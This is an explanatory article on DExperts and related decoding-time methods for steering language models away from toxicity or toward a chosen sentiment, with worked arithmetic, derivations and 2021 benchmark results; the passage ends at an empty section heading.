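# Steering language models with experts and anti-experts: DExperts and related decoding methods for toxicity and sentiment

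## Next-word probabilities, products of models and text steering before 2021

DExperts ("decoding-time experts") is a method for steering a language model's output without changing the model itself. It runs two other models alongside this base model, an expert trained on the wanted kind of text and an anti-expert trained on the unwanted kind. Before each word, it adds the expert's scores to the base model's and subtracts the anti-expert's. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *DExperts* and tested it on keeping toxic language out of a model's output and on making the output positive or negative in sentiment. Later researchers replaced the trained anti-expert with a prompt, or used the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's scores to transfer the effects of training from a small model to a large one.

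DExperts and related methods use simple arithmetic, most of which predates 2021. It is based on how a language model generates its next word and on the effect of multiplying or dividing several models' next-word probabilities.

### From scores to words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the model from OpenAI that most of the early steering experiments used, has about 50,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p that sum to one:

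pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "The film was" a model gives "good" a logit of 2, "long" a logit of 1 and "awful" a logit of 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Only the differences between the logits matter, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. A program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

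Always choosing the most likely next token often produces repetitive text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that 74% of the passages GPT-2 Large generated this way ended in a repetitive loop, compared with 0.3% of human-written passages. Sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, soon produces text that doesn't make sense. The vocabulary has a long tail of tokens with tiny probabilities that the model estimates poorly, and there are so many of them that sampling picks one too often.

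Their remedy, nucleus truncation, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities before sampling. With a share of 90%, "good" and "long" in the example already total 91.0%, so "awful" drops out and the other two rise to 73.1% and 26.9%. The set can range from a single token where the model is nearly certain to hundreds where many words would fit. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later gave a theoretical account of truncation in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language.

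Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For a single token it is one divided by the token's probability, so "good" has a perplexity of 1.5 in the example and "awful" one of 11.1. For a longer text it is the geometric mean of these values. Two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 give √(2 × 8) = 4, the same as for a uniform choice among four tokens at each step. Researchers use perplexity as a rough inverse measure of fluency, but lower is better only up to a point. In the experiment of Holtzman and colleagues, human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Always taking the most likely token gave 1.50, sampling from the whole vocabulary gave 22.73, and nucleus sampling with a share of 95% gave 13.13, the closest to the human value. GPT-2 Large scored all these texts and generated the machine-written ones, whereas Liu and colleagues scored steered text with the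 larger GPT-2 XL, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

### Votes and vetoes

Two models, A and B, may assign different probabilities to the word after "The film was". The table shows their probabilities and three ways of combining them. The last two columns are rescaled to sum to one.

| Token | Model A | Model B | Average | A times B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
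| good | 50% | 10% | 30% | 24.6% | 75.2% |
| long | 49% | 30% | 39.5% | 72.4% | 24.6% |
| awful | 1% | 60% | 30.5% | 3.0% | 0.25% |

Averaging gives "awful" a probability of 30.5%, because model B assigns it 0.60 even though model A assigns it only 0.01. With multiplication, a very low probability from one model can keep a word unlikely even if the other model favors it. The product for "awful" is 0.01 times 0.60, or 0.006, which becomes only 3.0% after rescaling. The most probable word after multiplication is "long", which both models rank second.

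Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, gave the multiplied combination its name, a product of experts. For n models f₁ to fₙ, the combined probability of an item d is the product of their probabilities for d, divided by the sum of the same product over every possible item c:

p(d) = f₁(d) × … × fₙ(d) / Σ_c [f₁(c) × … × fₙ(c)]

A product of models, unlike an average, can be sharper than any model in it, because each expert only needs to exclude whatever breaks its own constraint. In Hinton's example for sentences, one expert ensures that the tenses agree and another that the subject and verb agree in number, so only sentences that meet both constraints keep a high probability. Normalizing the product is hard in his setting because the sum in the denominator runs over every possible image or sentence. For a single next token, the sum has only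 one term per vocabulary entry, so it can be computed exactly.

Multiplying two next-token distributions amounts to adding their logits, and dividing them amounts to subtracting. Each probability is exp(z), where z is the token's logit, divided by a total that is the same for every token, and these totals cancel when the result is rescaled to sum to 1. The product of A and B is therefore proportional to exp(z_A + z_B), and the quotient to exp(z_A − z_B). Raising a distribution to a power α multiplies its logits by α.

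The last column of the table shows why division can be useful. If B is a model of scathing reviews, dividing by B almost eliminates "awful" and raises "good", which has a low probability under B. But division is riskier than multiplication. A probability is never more than one, so before rescaling, an extra factor in a product can never raise a token's score, whereas the factor 1/p can be arbitrarily large. Dividing B by A instead gives "awful" 98.7% of the total, because dividing by A's 1% multiplies B's figure by a hundred. A nonsensical token with a probability of one in a million under one model and one in a billion under the other could get a ratio of a thousand. Probability estimates are worst for such unlikely tokens, so truncation matters more here than in ordinary sampling.

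Subtracting a model also falls outside a theoretical guarantee for combining models. Hinton cites older work on "logarithmic opinion pools", which are weighted geometric means of several models' distributions. Such a pool is at least as close to the true distribution as its members are on average, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. The result requires nonnegative weights that sum to one, and a subtracted model has a negative weight.

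### Subtraction before DExperts

Researchers subtracted models anyway, and it often helped. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, were trying to cure dialogue systems of dullness. Their baseline, which learned from film subtitles, answered "I don't know" to almost anything; that reply and three other stock phrases made up 32% of its output. The trouble, they argued, was that such replies are likely whatever the message. So instead of the reply T with the highest probability given the message S, they looked for the one that maximises

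log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

where the second term is the log-probability of the reply with no message in view and λ sets the size of the penalty. They described this term as an anti-language model. To "How much time do you have here?" the baseline replied "I don't know", and the penalised system "Not long enough. Sorry, sir."

On the subtitle data, the score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose from 1.28 to 1.74. The number of different words as a share of all words written more than tripled. Liu and colleagues later used the same kind of diversity measure for single words, pairs and triples, calling the scores Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3. The evidence for subtraction here comes from automatic metrics, since the human judges in the study compared a different variant, one that reranks finished replies.

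The penalty on likely replies also penalized good grammar, because fluent sentences are likely. Li and colleagues expected no harm as long as λ stayed below one, because the first term should still rule out ungrammatical replies, but in practice some got through. They then applied the penalty only to the first few words of a reply, because those words largely determine the rest and the grammatical errors tended to appear late in the sentence.

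A pair of models can avoid part of this problem, because subtracting one model's log-probabilities from the other's cancels what they have in common. In *Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted to adapt a translation system from one domain to another, such as from law to medicine, without any translated medical text. They trained one language model on text from the new domain and one on text from the old, multiplied the difference of their log-probabilities by a constant β, and added the result to the log-probabilities of the translation system. DExperts took very nearly the same form two years later, with an expert in place of the medical model and an anti-expert in place of the legal one.

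Across eight combinations of language and domain, the difference raised BLEU by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Adding the new-domain model alone raised it by at most 0.14 points and in one case lowered it by 0.41, which is good evidence that the gain came from the subtraction. Still, in four of the eight settings the improved score remained below 6, which indicates poor translation. The method also struggled to produce words that were absent from the translation system's training data, because reweighting does little for words to which the base model gives almost no probability. In one example it dropped the drug name Abilify from the sentence.

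### How researchers scored toxicity in 2020

Tests of whether steering removes toxicity usually take their prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The dataset contains 100,000 English sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, each split in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long, serves as the prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and a classifier scores the toxicity of each continuation between 0 and 1.

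Two numbers summarise the scores. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, the small version of GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. Both measures reflect the worst of 25 continuations, so they make the model's typical output seem more toxic than it is. If each continuation independently had a 2.6% chance of scoring 0.5 or more, the toxicity probability would be 48%.

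Gehman and colleagues also tried adding a fixed bonus to each token's logit, based on how strongly the token is associated with non-toxic text. Toxicity probability on the same prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.39. Because the bonus ignores context, it cannot account for words that are harmless on their own but toxic in a particular sentence.

The classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. When three of the RealToxicityPrompts researchers checked the scores by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of a sample of human-written documents but on only 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output, the kind of text on which steering methods are scored. Perspective has also overrated the toxicity of text in African American English and of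 sentences that merely mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". A steering method can therefore lower its toxicity score by avoiding certain harmless words as well as by avoiding abuse. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the service scores each text in isolation, without information about who is speaking to whom.

The scores also change over time because Jigsaw has retrained the classifier, sometimes without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic prompts, down from the published count of 21,744. They also rescored the outputs of several steering methods, including DExperts. The average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a recent method, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% for the same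 text. Most of the older methods kept their relative positions, so comparisons within one paper are probably still valid if a single version of the classifier scored everything, but published scores from papers of different dates can't be compared. Researchers can fix this by rescoring the outputs, but only until December 31, 2026, when the service ends according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, so a record will remain.

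### The rival methods

Four earlier methods serve as baselines for DExperts, and two of them rely on training. DAPT, or domain-adaptive pretraining, continues the base model's training on chosen text, which for detoxification meant about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in a web corpus. CTRL, which Keskar and colleagues presented in *CTRL* (2019), is a separate language model trained on texts that begin with a control code, a label for the kind of text that follows. The user steers the model by choosing the code.

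The other two leave the base model's weights unchanged. PPLM, from Dathathri and colleagues' *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), attaches a small classifier to the base model and uses the classifier's gradient at every step to shift the model's internal state towards the desired attribute. This takes so much computation that researchers usually test PPLM on only a fraction of the prompts.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) is the method most similar to DExperts. It uses a small language model trained to predict text in a wanted and an unwanted mode. For each candidate token, it applies Bayes' rule to the two predictions to compute the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class. It then multiplies the base model's probability for the token by this figure, raised to a power. Because the figure is itself a probability, it can reduce a token's weight to near zero but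 cannot increase it before rescaling. DExperts uses the ratio of its two models' probabilities directly, which has no such upper limit.

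## The DExperts formula and its justification

At every step DExperts works with three sets of logits: z from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. All three models read the same text, namely the prompt and whatever DExperts has written so far. Liu and colleagues draw the next token from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α is the steering strength. Since adding logits multiplies probabilities and subtracting them divides, the rule has an equal form in terms of the models' probabilities:

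P · (P⁺ / P⁻)^α, rescaled to sum to one

The ratio P⁺/P⁻ multiplies each token's base probability. It is 1 when the expert and the anti-expert assign the token equal probability, above 1 when the token is more typical of the wanted text, and below 1 when it is more typical of the unwanted text. When α is zero, the base model's probabilities are unchanged. A negative α swaps the roles of the two small models, so the same pair can steer text towards either positive or negative sentiment. The formula could also combine several experts and anti-experts by adding the experts' logits and subtracting the anti-experts', although Liu and colleagues did not try this.

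### One decoding step

A single step runs as follows:

1. The base model, the expert and the anti-expert each read the text so far and give every token in the vocabulary a logit.
2. The program applies nucleus truncation, with a share of 90%, to the base model alone and gives every token outside the nucleus a base logit of minus infinity.
3. The program multiplies z⁺ − z⁻ by α and adds the result to the base logits.
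4. Softmax turns the sums into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random and appends it to the text.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the step with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A toxic model gives "her" more weight than "his", and "her" can lead to violence in the text that follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens remain after truncation and that α is 2, the value they used to reduce toxicity.

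| | his | her | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, P | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Expert, P⁺ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Anti-expert, P⁻ | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Multiplier, (P⁺/P⁻)² | 4 | 0.11 | 4 |
| P times multiplier | 1.20 | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| DExperts, after rescaling | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

"Her" drops from the likeliest token to a probability of about 2%, even though both small models consider it plausible. The expert gives it 20% and the anti-expert gives it three times as much. The drop comes from the ratio between these probabilities, because squaring it turns the factor of three into nine. In the same example from Liu and colleagues' slides, the man in GPT-2's continuation grabs her hand and grips it as she tries to pull away, whereas with DExperts he grabs the car keys and flees the house.

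### Why truncation comes first

Truncation keeps unreliable ratios of tiny probabilities from determining the next word. If the example had a fourth token, a stray word fragment with a base-model probability of 0.0001, the expert might give it 0.001 and the anti-expert 0.00001. The ratio of those two probabilities is 100, or 10,000 when squared. Without truncation, the fragment's weight would be 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, nearly as large as the 1.20 for "his", and after rescaling it would have a 29% chance of being the next word.

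Truncating the base model's distribution before combining it with the small models removes the fragment. "His", "her" and "a" already account for almost all of the base model's probability, so the fragment's logit becomes minus infinity, and no finite difference between expert and anti-expert can bring it back. The small models can then only redistribute probability among words that are already plausible under the base model. Truncating afterwards would not remove the fragment, because a token with 29% probability easily makes it into a 90% nucleus. Liu and colleagues sample from the combined distribution without truncating it again.

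*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) applies a similar safeguard to classifier-free guidance, a relative of DExperts that exaggerates the effect of a prompt. It argues that a token with very little probability under the normally prompted model is a bad choice even if it fits the prompt extremely well. The paper acknowledges that a probability threshold departs from the method's probabilistic interpretation, but defends it because it works well in practice. Truncation in DExperts is likewise a practical fix for unreliable ratios, and none of the derivations below requires it.

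Restricting the choice to the base model's nucleus also limits steering. If the base model gives one token more than 90% of the probability, that token is the whole nucleus, and DExperts must choose it whatever the value of α. If every token in the nucleus leads towards an insult, DExperts can pick only the least bad one.

### What the expert adds

An anti-expert by itself already says which words to avoid, so it may seem unnecessary to train an expert as well. Liu and colleagues tested this with the anti-only variant, in which the base model takes the expert's place. Substituting z for z⁺ gives

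softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

With the same numbers and α = 2, the probabilities are about 0.44 for "his", 0.12 for "her" and 0.44 for "a". "Her" is now six times as likely as under the full method because the base model itself gives it a fairly high probability, which weakens the contrast with the anti-expert. Raising α to about 4.4 would bring "her" back to 2%.

But a larger α also magnifies every other difference between the base model and the anti-expert, and many of these are unrelated to toxicity. Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on toxic public comments, whereas the base model learned from web pages of all kinds. If the word "article" is common in comments, the anti-expert might give it a probability of 0.10 where the base model gives it 0.02. With α = 2, the anti-only variant would then multiply the weight of this harmless word by 0.2 squared, reducing it to a twenty-fifth. At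 α = 4.4, the reduction is more than a thousandfold. Words that are rare in comments get a boost that is also unrelated to toxicity.

An expert trained on harmless comments removes this distortion. It also gives "article" a probability of about 0.10, so the ratio is 1 and the base probability doesn't change. More generally, each small model's probability for a token reflects its original training, the habits of its domain, and the attribute in question. To the extent that these influences multiply, the first two appear in both P⁺ and P⁻ and cancel in the ratio, which leaves the attribute. This is also why the expert need not be a model of perfectly clean text. Liu and colleagues doubt that a model can be free of social bias, and they use the expert to model the same domain as the anti-expert, to make the contrast more effective. They think the anti-only variant probably writes less fluent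 and less varied text because its contrast is weaker.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the cancellation with a positive and a negative expert trained on film reviews. Given the prompt "Trust in automation can only evolve from", the positive expert alone produces text about the heart of a story and the freshness of its premise, and the negative expert alone produces text about old Hollywood. When both are combined with the base model, the continuation stays on the topic of automation, whether it is steered toward positive or negative sentiment.

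The cancellation fails when the two small models differ in more than the attribute. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use the same formula to make a large model forget events after a given date, so that investors can test its forecasts on past data. One small model learns the material to forget and the other the material to keep. In their numbered lists of stock recommendations, a small model might predict a ticker symbol after "1." where the large model would write a company name. If only one small model shares the large model's format, the difference between the small models reflects formatting as well as knowledge, and the output can become unstable.

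### The ratio as evidence

One way to justify the formula is Bayes' rule. Suppose the expert and the anti-expert are accurate models of wanted and unwanted text. Then the ratio P⁺/P⁻ for a token measures how strongly the token suggests that the text is of the wanted kind:

odds after the token = odds before the token × P⁺/P⁻

If the odds that the text is of the wanted kind start even, "her" in the example moves them to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. "His" or "a" moves them to 2 to 1, or 67%.

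To generate text of the wanted kind, we apply Bayes' rule and multiply each token's base probability by this probability. The products are 0.20 for "his", 0.10 for "her" and 0.20 for "a", which rescale to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, exactly the expert's own distribution. They match because the base probabilities in this example are the average of the expert's and the anti-expert's. The base model therefore describes an equal mixture of wanted and unwanted text, and conditioning on the wanted half gives the expert's distribution. With perfect models of a single body of text, sampling from the expert alone would be enough. DExperts is useful because a real expert is a narrow and often small model, and its probabilities are more reliable when compared with the anti-expert's than when used alone to generate text.

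Even at α = 1, DExperts changes the base model's probabilities more than Bayes' rule does, giving "her" 0.10 rather than 0.20. It multiplies them by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, which is proportional to the odds that the text is of the wanted kind, whereas Bayes' rule uses the probability. The two are nearly the same when the wanted kind of text is rare, since odds of 1 to 99 are a probability of 1%. In detoxification, however, the wanted kind is usually common, because most text is harmless. Raising the probability of harmless text from 98% to 99% barely changes a token's weight under Bayes' rule, but it roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 99. DExperts therefore gives more weight to words that are conspicuously unlike toxic comments than to words that are merely harmless. GeDi does this less because it converts its ratio into a probability.

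An α above 1 overcounts each token's evidence. At α = 2, the formula counts it twice, as if it came from two independent sources. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023), Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues object that researchers add such exponents ad hoc and that the result no longer has a Bayesian interpretation, for instance when steering away from an attribute. Liu and colleagues did choose α = 2 based on the trade-off between toxicity and fluency.

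*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) uses the same kind of exponent. Its target for a text w and a prompt c is P(w) · P(c|w)^γ, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to P(w|c)^γ / P(w)^(γ−1). This expression has the form of the anti-only rule with γ = 1 + α, with the prompted model as the base model and the unprompted model as the anti-expert.

Merchant and Levy interpret α in a way that gives it a clearer meaning. They want to sample from a large model Q that nobody has trained, using only another large model, P, and two small ones, q and p. Their formula assumes that Q differs from P in the same way as q differs from p. It reproduces Q exactly if the difference between the large models' logits is α times the difference between the small models' logits. In that case, α is a conversion factor between the small models and the large ones. Merchant and Levy searched values from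 0.5 to 1.5 for small neural models but from 5 to 30 for trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. A strength that works for one pair of models is therefore a poor guide to the right strength for another.

This reading fits DExperts less well, because its anti-expert is not a small copy of the base model. The base model is an ordinary model of web text, and a harmless version of it may not differ from it in the way that harmless comments differ from toxic ones.

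### The formula as an optimum

Liu and colleagues call their combination a product of experts, after Hinton, but his method only multiplies distributions, whereas DExperts also divides by one, raising P⁻ to the power −α. For a single token, 1/P⁻ can still be rescaled into a proper distribution and treated as another factor in the product, because the vocabulary is finite. However, a low probability under the anti-expert makes a token more likely, whereas in Hinton's products a low probability under any expert can rule an outcome out.

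Dekoninck and colleagues supply a derivation that allows negative exponents. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(R‖Q), which is the average of log(R(x)/Q(x)) over tokens x drawn from R. Given models Q₁ to Qₙ with coefficients λ₁ to λₙ, they look for the next-token distribution R that minimizes

λ₁D(R‖Q₁) + … + λₙD(R‖Qₙ)

Their Theorem 1 gives the solution:

R = softmax((λ₁ log Q₁ + … + λₙ log Qₙ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ))

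In DExperts the coefficients are 1 for the base model, α for the expert and −α for the anti-expert. They sum to 1, so the denominator is 1, which leaves the DExperts formula. R is then the best compromise between closeness to the base model, closeness to the expert and distance from the anti-expert.

In the proof, each divergence contains a term log R(x), and the coefficients of these terms add up to 1 + α − α = 1. The other logarithms combine into the logarithm of P(P⁺/P⁻)^α. The sum is therefore, up to a constant, the divergence between R and the rescaled product. This divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal.

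The theorem requires the coefficients to have a positive sum. If the sum is negative, the problem becomes maximizing a divergence, which Dekoninck and colleagues dismiss as meaningless. If the sum is zero, as it would be for α(z⁺ − z⁻) without the base model, log R drops out, and the minimum puts all the probability on the token with the highest ratio of expert to anti-expert probability. The base model's coefficient of 1 keeps the solution spread over several tokens. The anti-only coefficients, 1 + α and −α, also sum to one, so the theorem covers that variant too.

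The result also requires every model to give every token a nonzero probability, so with truncation it holds only inside the nucleus. The coefficients may vary from token to token as long as their sum stays constant. Dekoninck and colleagues use such varying coefficients to build a union operator, which limits the subtraction to tokens that the anti-expert favors.

The expert and anti-expert terms can also be merged, which makes the role of α easier to see. Minimizing the sum is the same as minimizing

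D(R‖P) − α × (average of log(P⁺/P⁻) over tokens drawn from R)

The first term measures how far a distribution moves from the base model, the second measures the gain in evidence for the attribute, and α sets their relative weight. In the worked example, using natural logarithms, the base model scores 0.05, the expert scores −0.58, and the DExperts distribution scores −0.89, the lowest score possible for any distribution over the three tokens.

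This is a better justification than the Bayesian one, since it covers every positive α and does not count the same evidence twice. But it proves only that the formula is optimal for the quantity Dekoninck and colleagues chose to minimize, and other measures of closeness would give other formulas. The theorem also takes the two small models as given, so if their ratio is wrong for a token, the optimum is wrong in the same way.

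### Tokens and whole texts

Everything so far concerns one token at a time. Combining the three models' probabilities for complete texts in the same way gives a different distribution from the one DExperts samples from, because DExperts rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every token.

In an invented example, a model continues "The waiter was" with two tokens. The first is "a" or "very", and the base model, expert and anti-expert all give each a probability of 0.5. After "very", the next token is "tall" or "late", and the three models again give the same probabilities. After "a", the base model gives "fool" 0.96 and "gem" 0.04, while the expert gives them 0.20 and 0.80 and the anti-expert 0.80 and 0.20. With α = 1, "fool" has a weight of 0.96 × (0.20/0.80) = 0.24 and "gem" a weight of 0.04 × (0.80/0.20) = 0.16. These weights sum to only 0.40, so DExperts rescales them to 60% and 40%.

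| Continuation | Rescaled at every token | Rescaled once, over whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| a fool | 30% | 17.1% |
| a gem | 20% | 11.4% |
| very tall / very late | 50% | 71.4% |

The token-level rule produces the insult almost twice as often as the product over whole texts does. At the first token, nothing in the rule lowers the probability of "a". At the second, the rule can only divide probability between "fool" and "gem". The low sum of 0.40 shows that "a" was a poor start, but rescaling discards that information. The product over whole texts keeps it and moves probability from every text that begins with "a" to those that begin with "very".

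*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) showed how to restore the lost information. The paper multiplied one model's predictions under several prompts and noted that the sum of the products before rescaling is the missing correction. In the waiter example, every text that begins with "a" gets a weight of 0.40 and every other text gets a weight of 1. Multiplying the middle column of the table by these weights gives 12, 8 and 50, which rescale to the figures in the last column.

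Applying the weights only at the end would waste computation on texts that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo, a standard family of sampling algorithms, applies them during generation. It keeps a set of partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps, which *Sampling for Quality* (2026) sets out for a method that steers text with a reward function. The algorithm extends each particle by a token, then multiplies the particle's weight by the new correction. If the weights have become too unequal, it draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts are copied and poor ones are dropped.

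With ten particles in the example, about five begin with "a" and five with "very". After the second token, each "a" particle has a weight of 0.40 and each "very" particle has a weight of 1. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 8.4, meaning the ten particles are worth about 8.4 equally weighted ones. If the program redraws the particles at that point, it keeps on average 2.9 texts that begin with "a" and 7.1 that begin with "very", which matches the exact answer of 28.6% and 71.4%.

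Lew and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a stricter kind of steering, a ban on words longer than five letters. Blocking forbidden tokens one at a time led the model to write "mortg" and "infl", fragments that it could not complete within the limit. Their sampler, which penalizes a text once it becomes hard to continue, avoided such fragments and used about as much computation as beam search, a common decoding method that also keeps several partial texts.

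A penalty of this kind comes only after the bad choice, so Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) try to anticipate it in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Choosing the first token correctly would require adding up the final scores of all possible continuations, each weighted by its probability. There are too many to list, so they train a "twist function" to estimate this sum from the partial text. In the waiter example, a perfect twist function would return 0.40 for "a" and 1 for "very", which would give the first token the right probabilities. A poor estimate makes the sampler less efficient but does not change its target, because the estimates cancel out of a particle's weight once the text is complete. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) explains this for a sampler that enforces a given sentence structure.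 Zhao and colleagues used their method to sample undesirable outputs, which are useful for safety testing, and to write reviews of a chosen sentiment.

The gap between the two kinds of product can be large in a real model. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiplied GPT-2's predictions after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. They scored 200 completions under each product and compared the scores with the probabilities that GPT-2 gives after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the product over whole texts and 0.090, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the token-level product. The token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy", since "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". This is a toy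 experiment with one pair of prompts, but the error is the same as in the waiter example.

On practical tasks the benefit was smaller. When Chan and colleagues had Phi-4 sort words, it got 26.2% right with the better of two prompts, 26.2% with the token-level product of both, and 28.5% with sequential Monte Carlo using ten particles, though the error margins of the last two figures overlap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the Monte Carlo product did worse than the better prompt with all three models tested. The Monte Carlo method is also slower than the token-level combination. On one task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it took 4.62 seconds per answer with ten particles and 19.54 with 75, compared with 1.93 for the token-level combination and 0.33 for the model alone.

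For text that must follow a formal grammar, *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a correction that takes less computation. A lightweight model estimates, for each candidate token, the probability that the language model's completed text will satisfy the grammar. The method then multiplies the token's probability by this estimate. The lightweight model relies on the internal state of the program that checks the grammar, and a toxicity expert has no equivalent state.

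Token-level rescaling is probably less of a problem for DExperts than for a word ban, because its small models' next-token probabilities partly reflect what tends to come later. If toxic comments continue "The waiter was" with "a" more often than non-toxic ones do, a good anti-expert gives "a" a higher probability than the expert does, and the formula penalizes the word before any insult appears. The waiter example omits this effect because it assumes that both models assign the same probabilities at the first token.

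Taking the product over whole texts is also risky when the method subtracts an anti-expert. Chan and colleagues tested only combinations with positive weights, in which an unlikely text stays unlikely. With an anti-expert, the multipliers compound across tokens. If the expert assigns each of 20 tokens twice the probability that the anti-expert does, then at α = 2 the whole text gains a factor of 4²⁰, or about a trillion. A few odd texts to which the anti-expert assigns extremely low probability could dominate the distribution, much as the stray fragment nearly dominated a single step. Rescaling at every token prevents this because no token can have a probability above one, however large its multiplier. An exact sampler for the whole-text product would follow the formula more closely, but it could well produce worse text.

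## Detoxification results

In their main test, Liu and colleagues tried to keep GPT-2 from producing toxic text after harmless prompts. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts without steering and for 13% with DExperts. The steered text was about as varied and only slightly less fluent. Later tests on GPT-2 support this result, although changes to the toxicity classifier have made the published scores obsolete. On models about nine times as large, a simpler form of DExperts still reduced toxicity, but either the reduction was smaller or fluency fell more.

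### The 2021 experiment

The base model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy as the expert and another as the anti-expert, using public comments from a competition that Jigsaw ran on the data-science website Kaggle. They trained the anti-expert on the 159,782 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on the 1,401,762 comments that no annotator had. They left out comments that only a minority had marked as toxic, which should sharpen the contrast between the two models.

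Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each method generated 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each, with nucleus truncation at 90%. They ran PPLM, by far the slowest method, on only 1,000 of the prompts. They set the steering strength α to 2 after trying values from 1.0 to 2.2. They scored toxicity with Perspective API and measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL.

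| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.45 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.58 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.61 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.21 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.03 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
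| DExperts, anti-only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.02 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.41 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

DExperts has the lowest toxicity in the table on both measures, and its diversity is within 0.01 of GPT-2's. With 10,000 prompts, random variation in the toxicity probabilities is at most about one percentage point, so the differences between most rows are real. The exception is PPLM, whose toxicity probability of 0.518 is indistinguishable from GPT-2's 0.520.

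Toxicity probability counts prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, so the share of continuations that are toxic is much smaller. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, about 2.9% of GPT-2's continuations would be toxic, compared with 0.55% of those from DExperts, roughly a fivefold reduction. With DExperts, about 1,280 of the 10,000 harmless prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation.

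In one published example, the prompt describes a woman who kisses a man, takes pictures with him in a photo booth and "watched him". In GPT-2's continuation, he has sex with a pregnant woman in a bathroom. In DExperts' continuations, he goes about his daily chores "like a good girlfriend should" with α = 1, and plays drums on a rooftop patio with his band with α = 2. GPT-2's continuation is sexual rather than abusive, so in this case DExperts steered away from sexual content as much as from abusive language.

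Liu and colleagues used only non-toxic prompts because they were concerned with users who receive harmful text unexpectedly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well DExperts works when the prompt is toxic.

### What each comparison isolates

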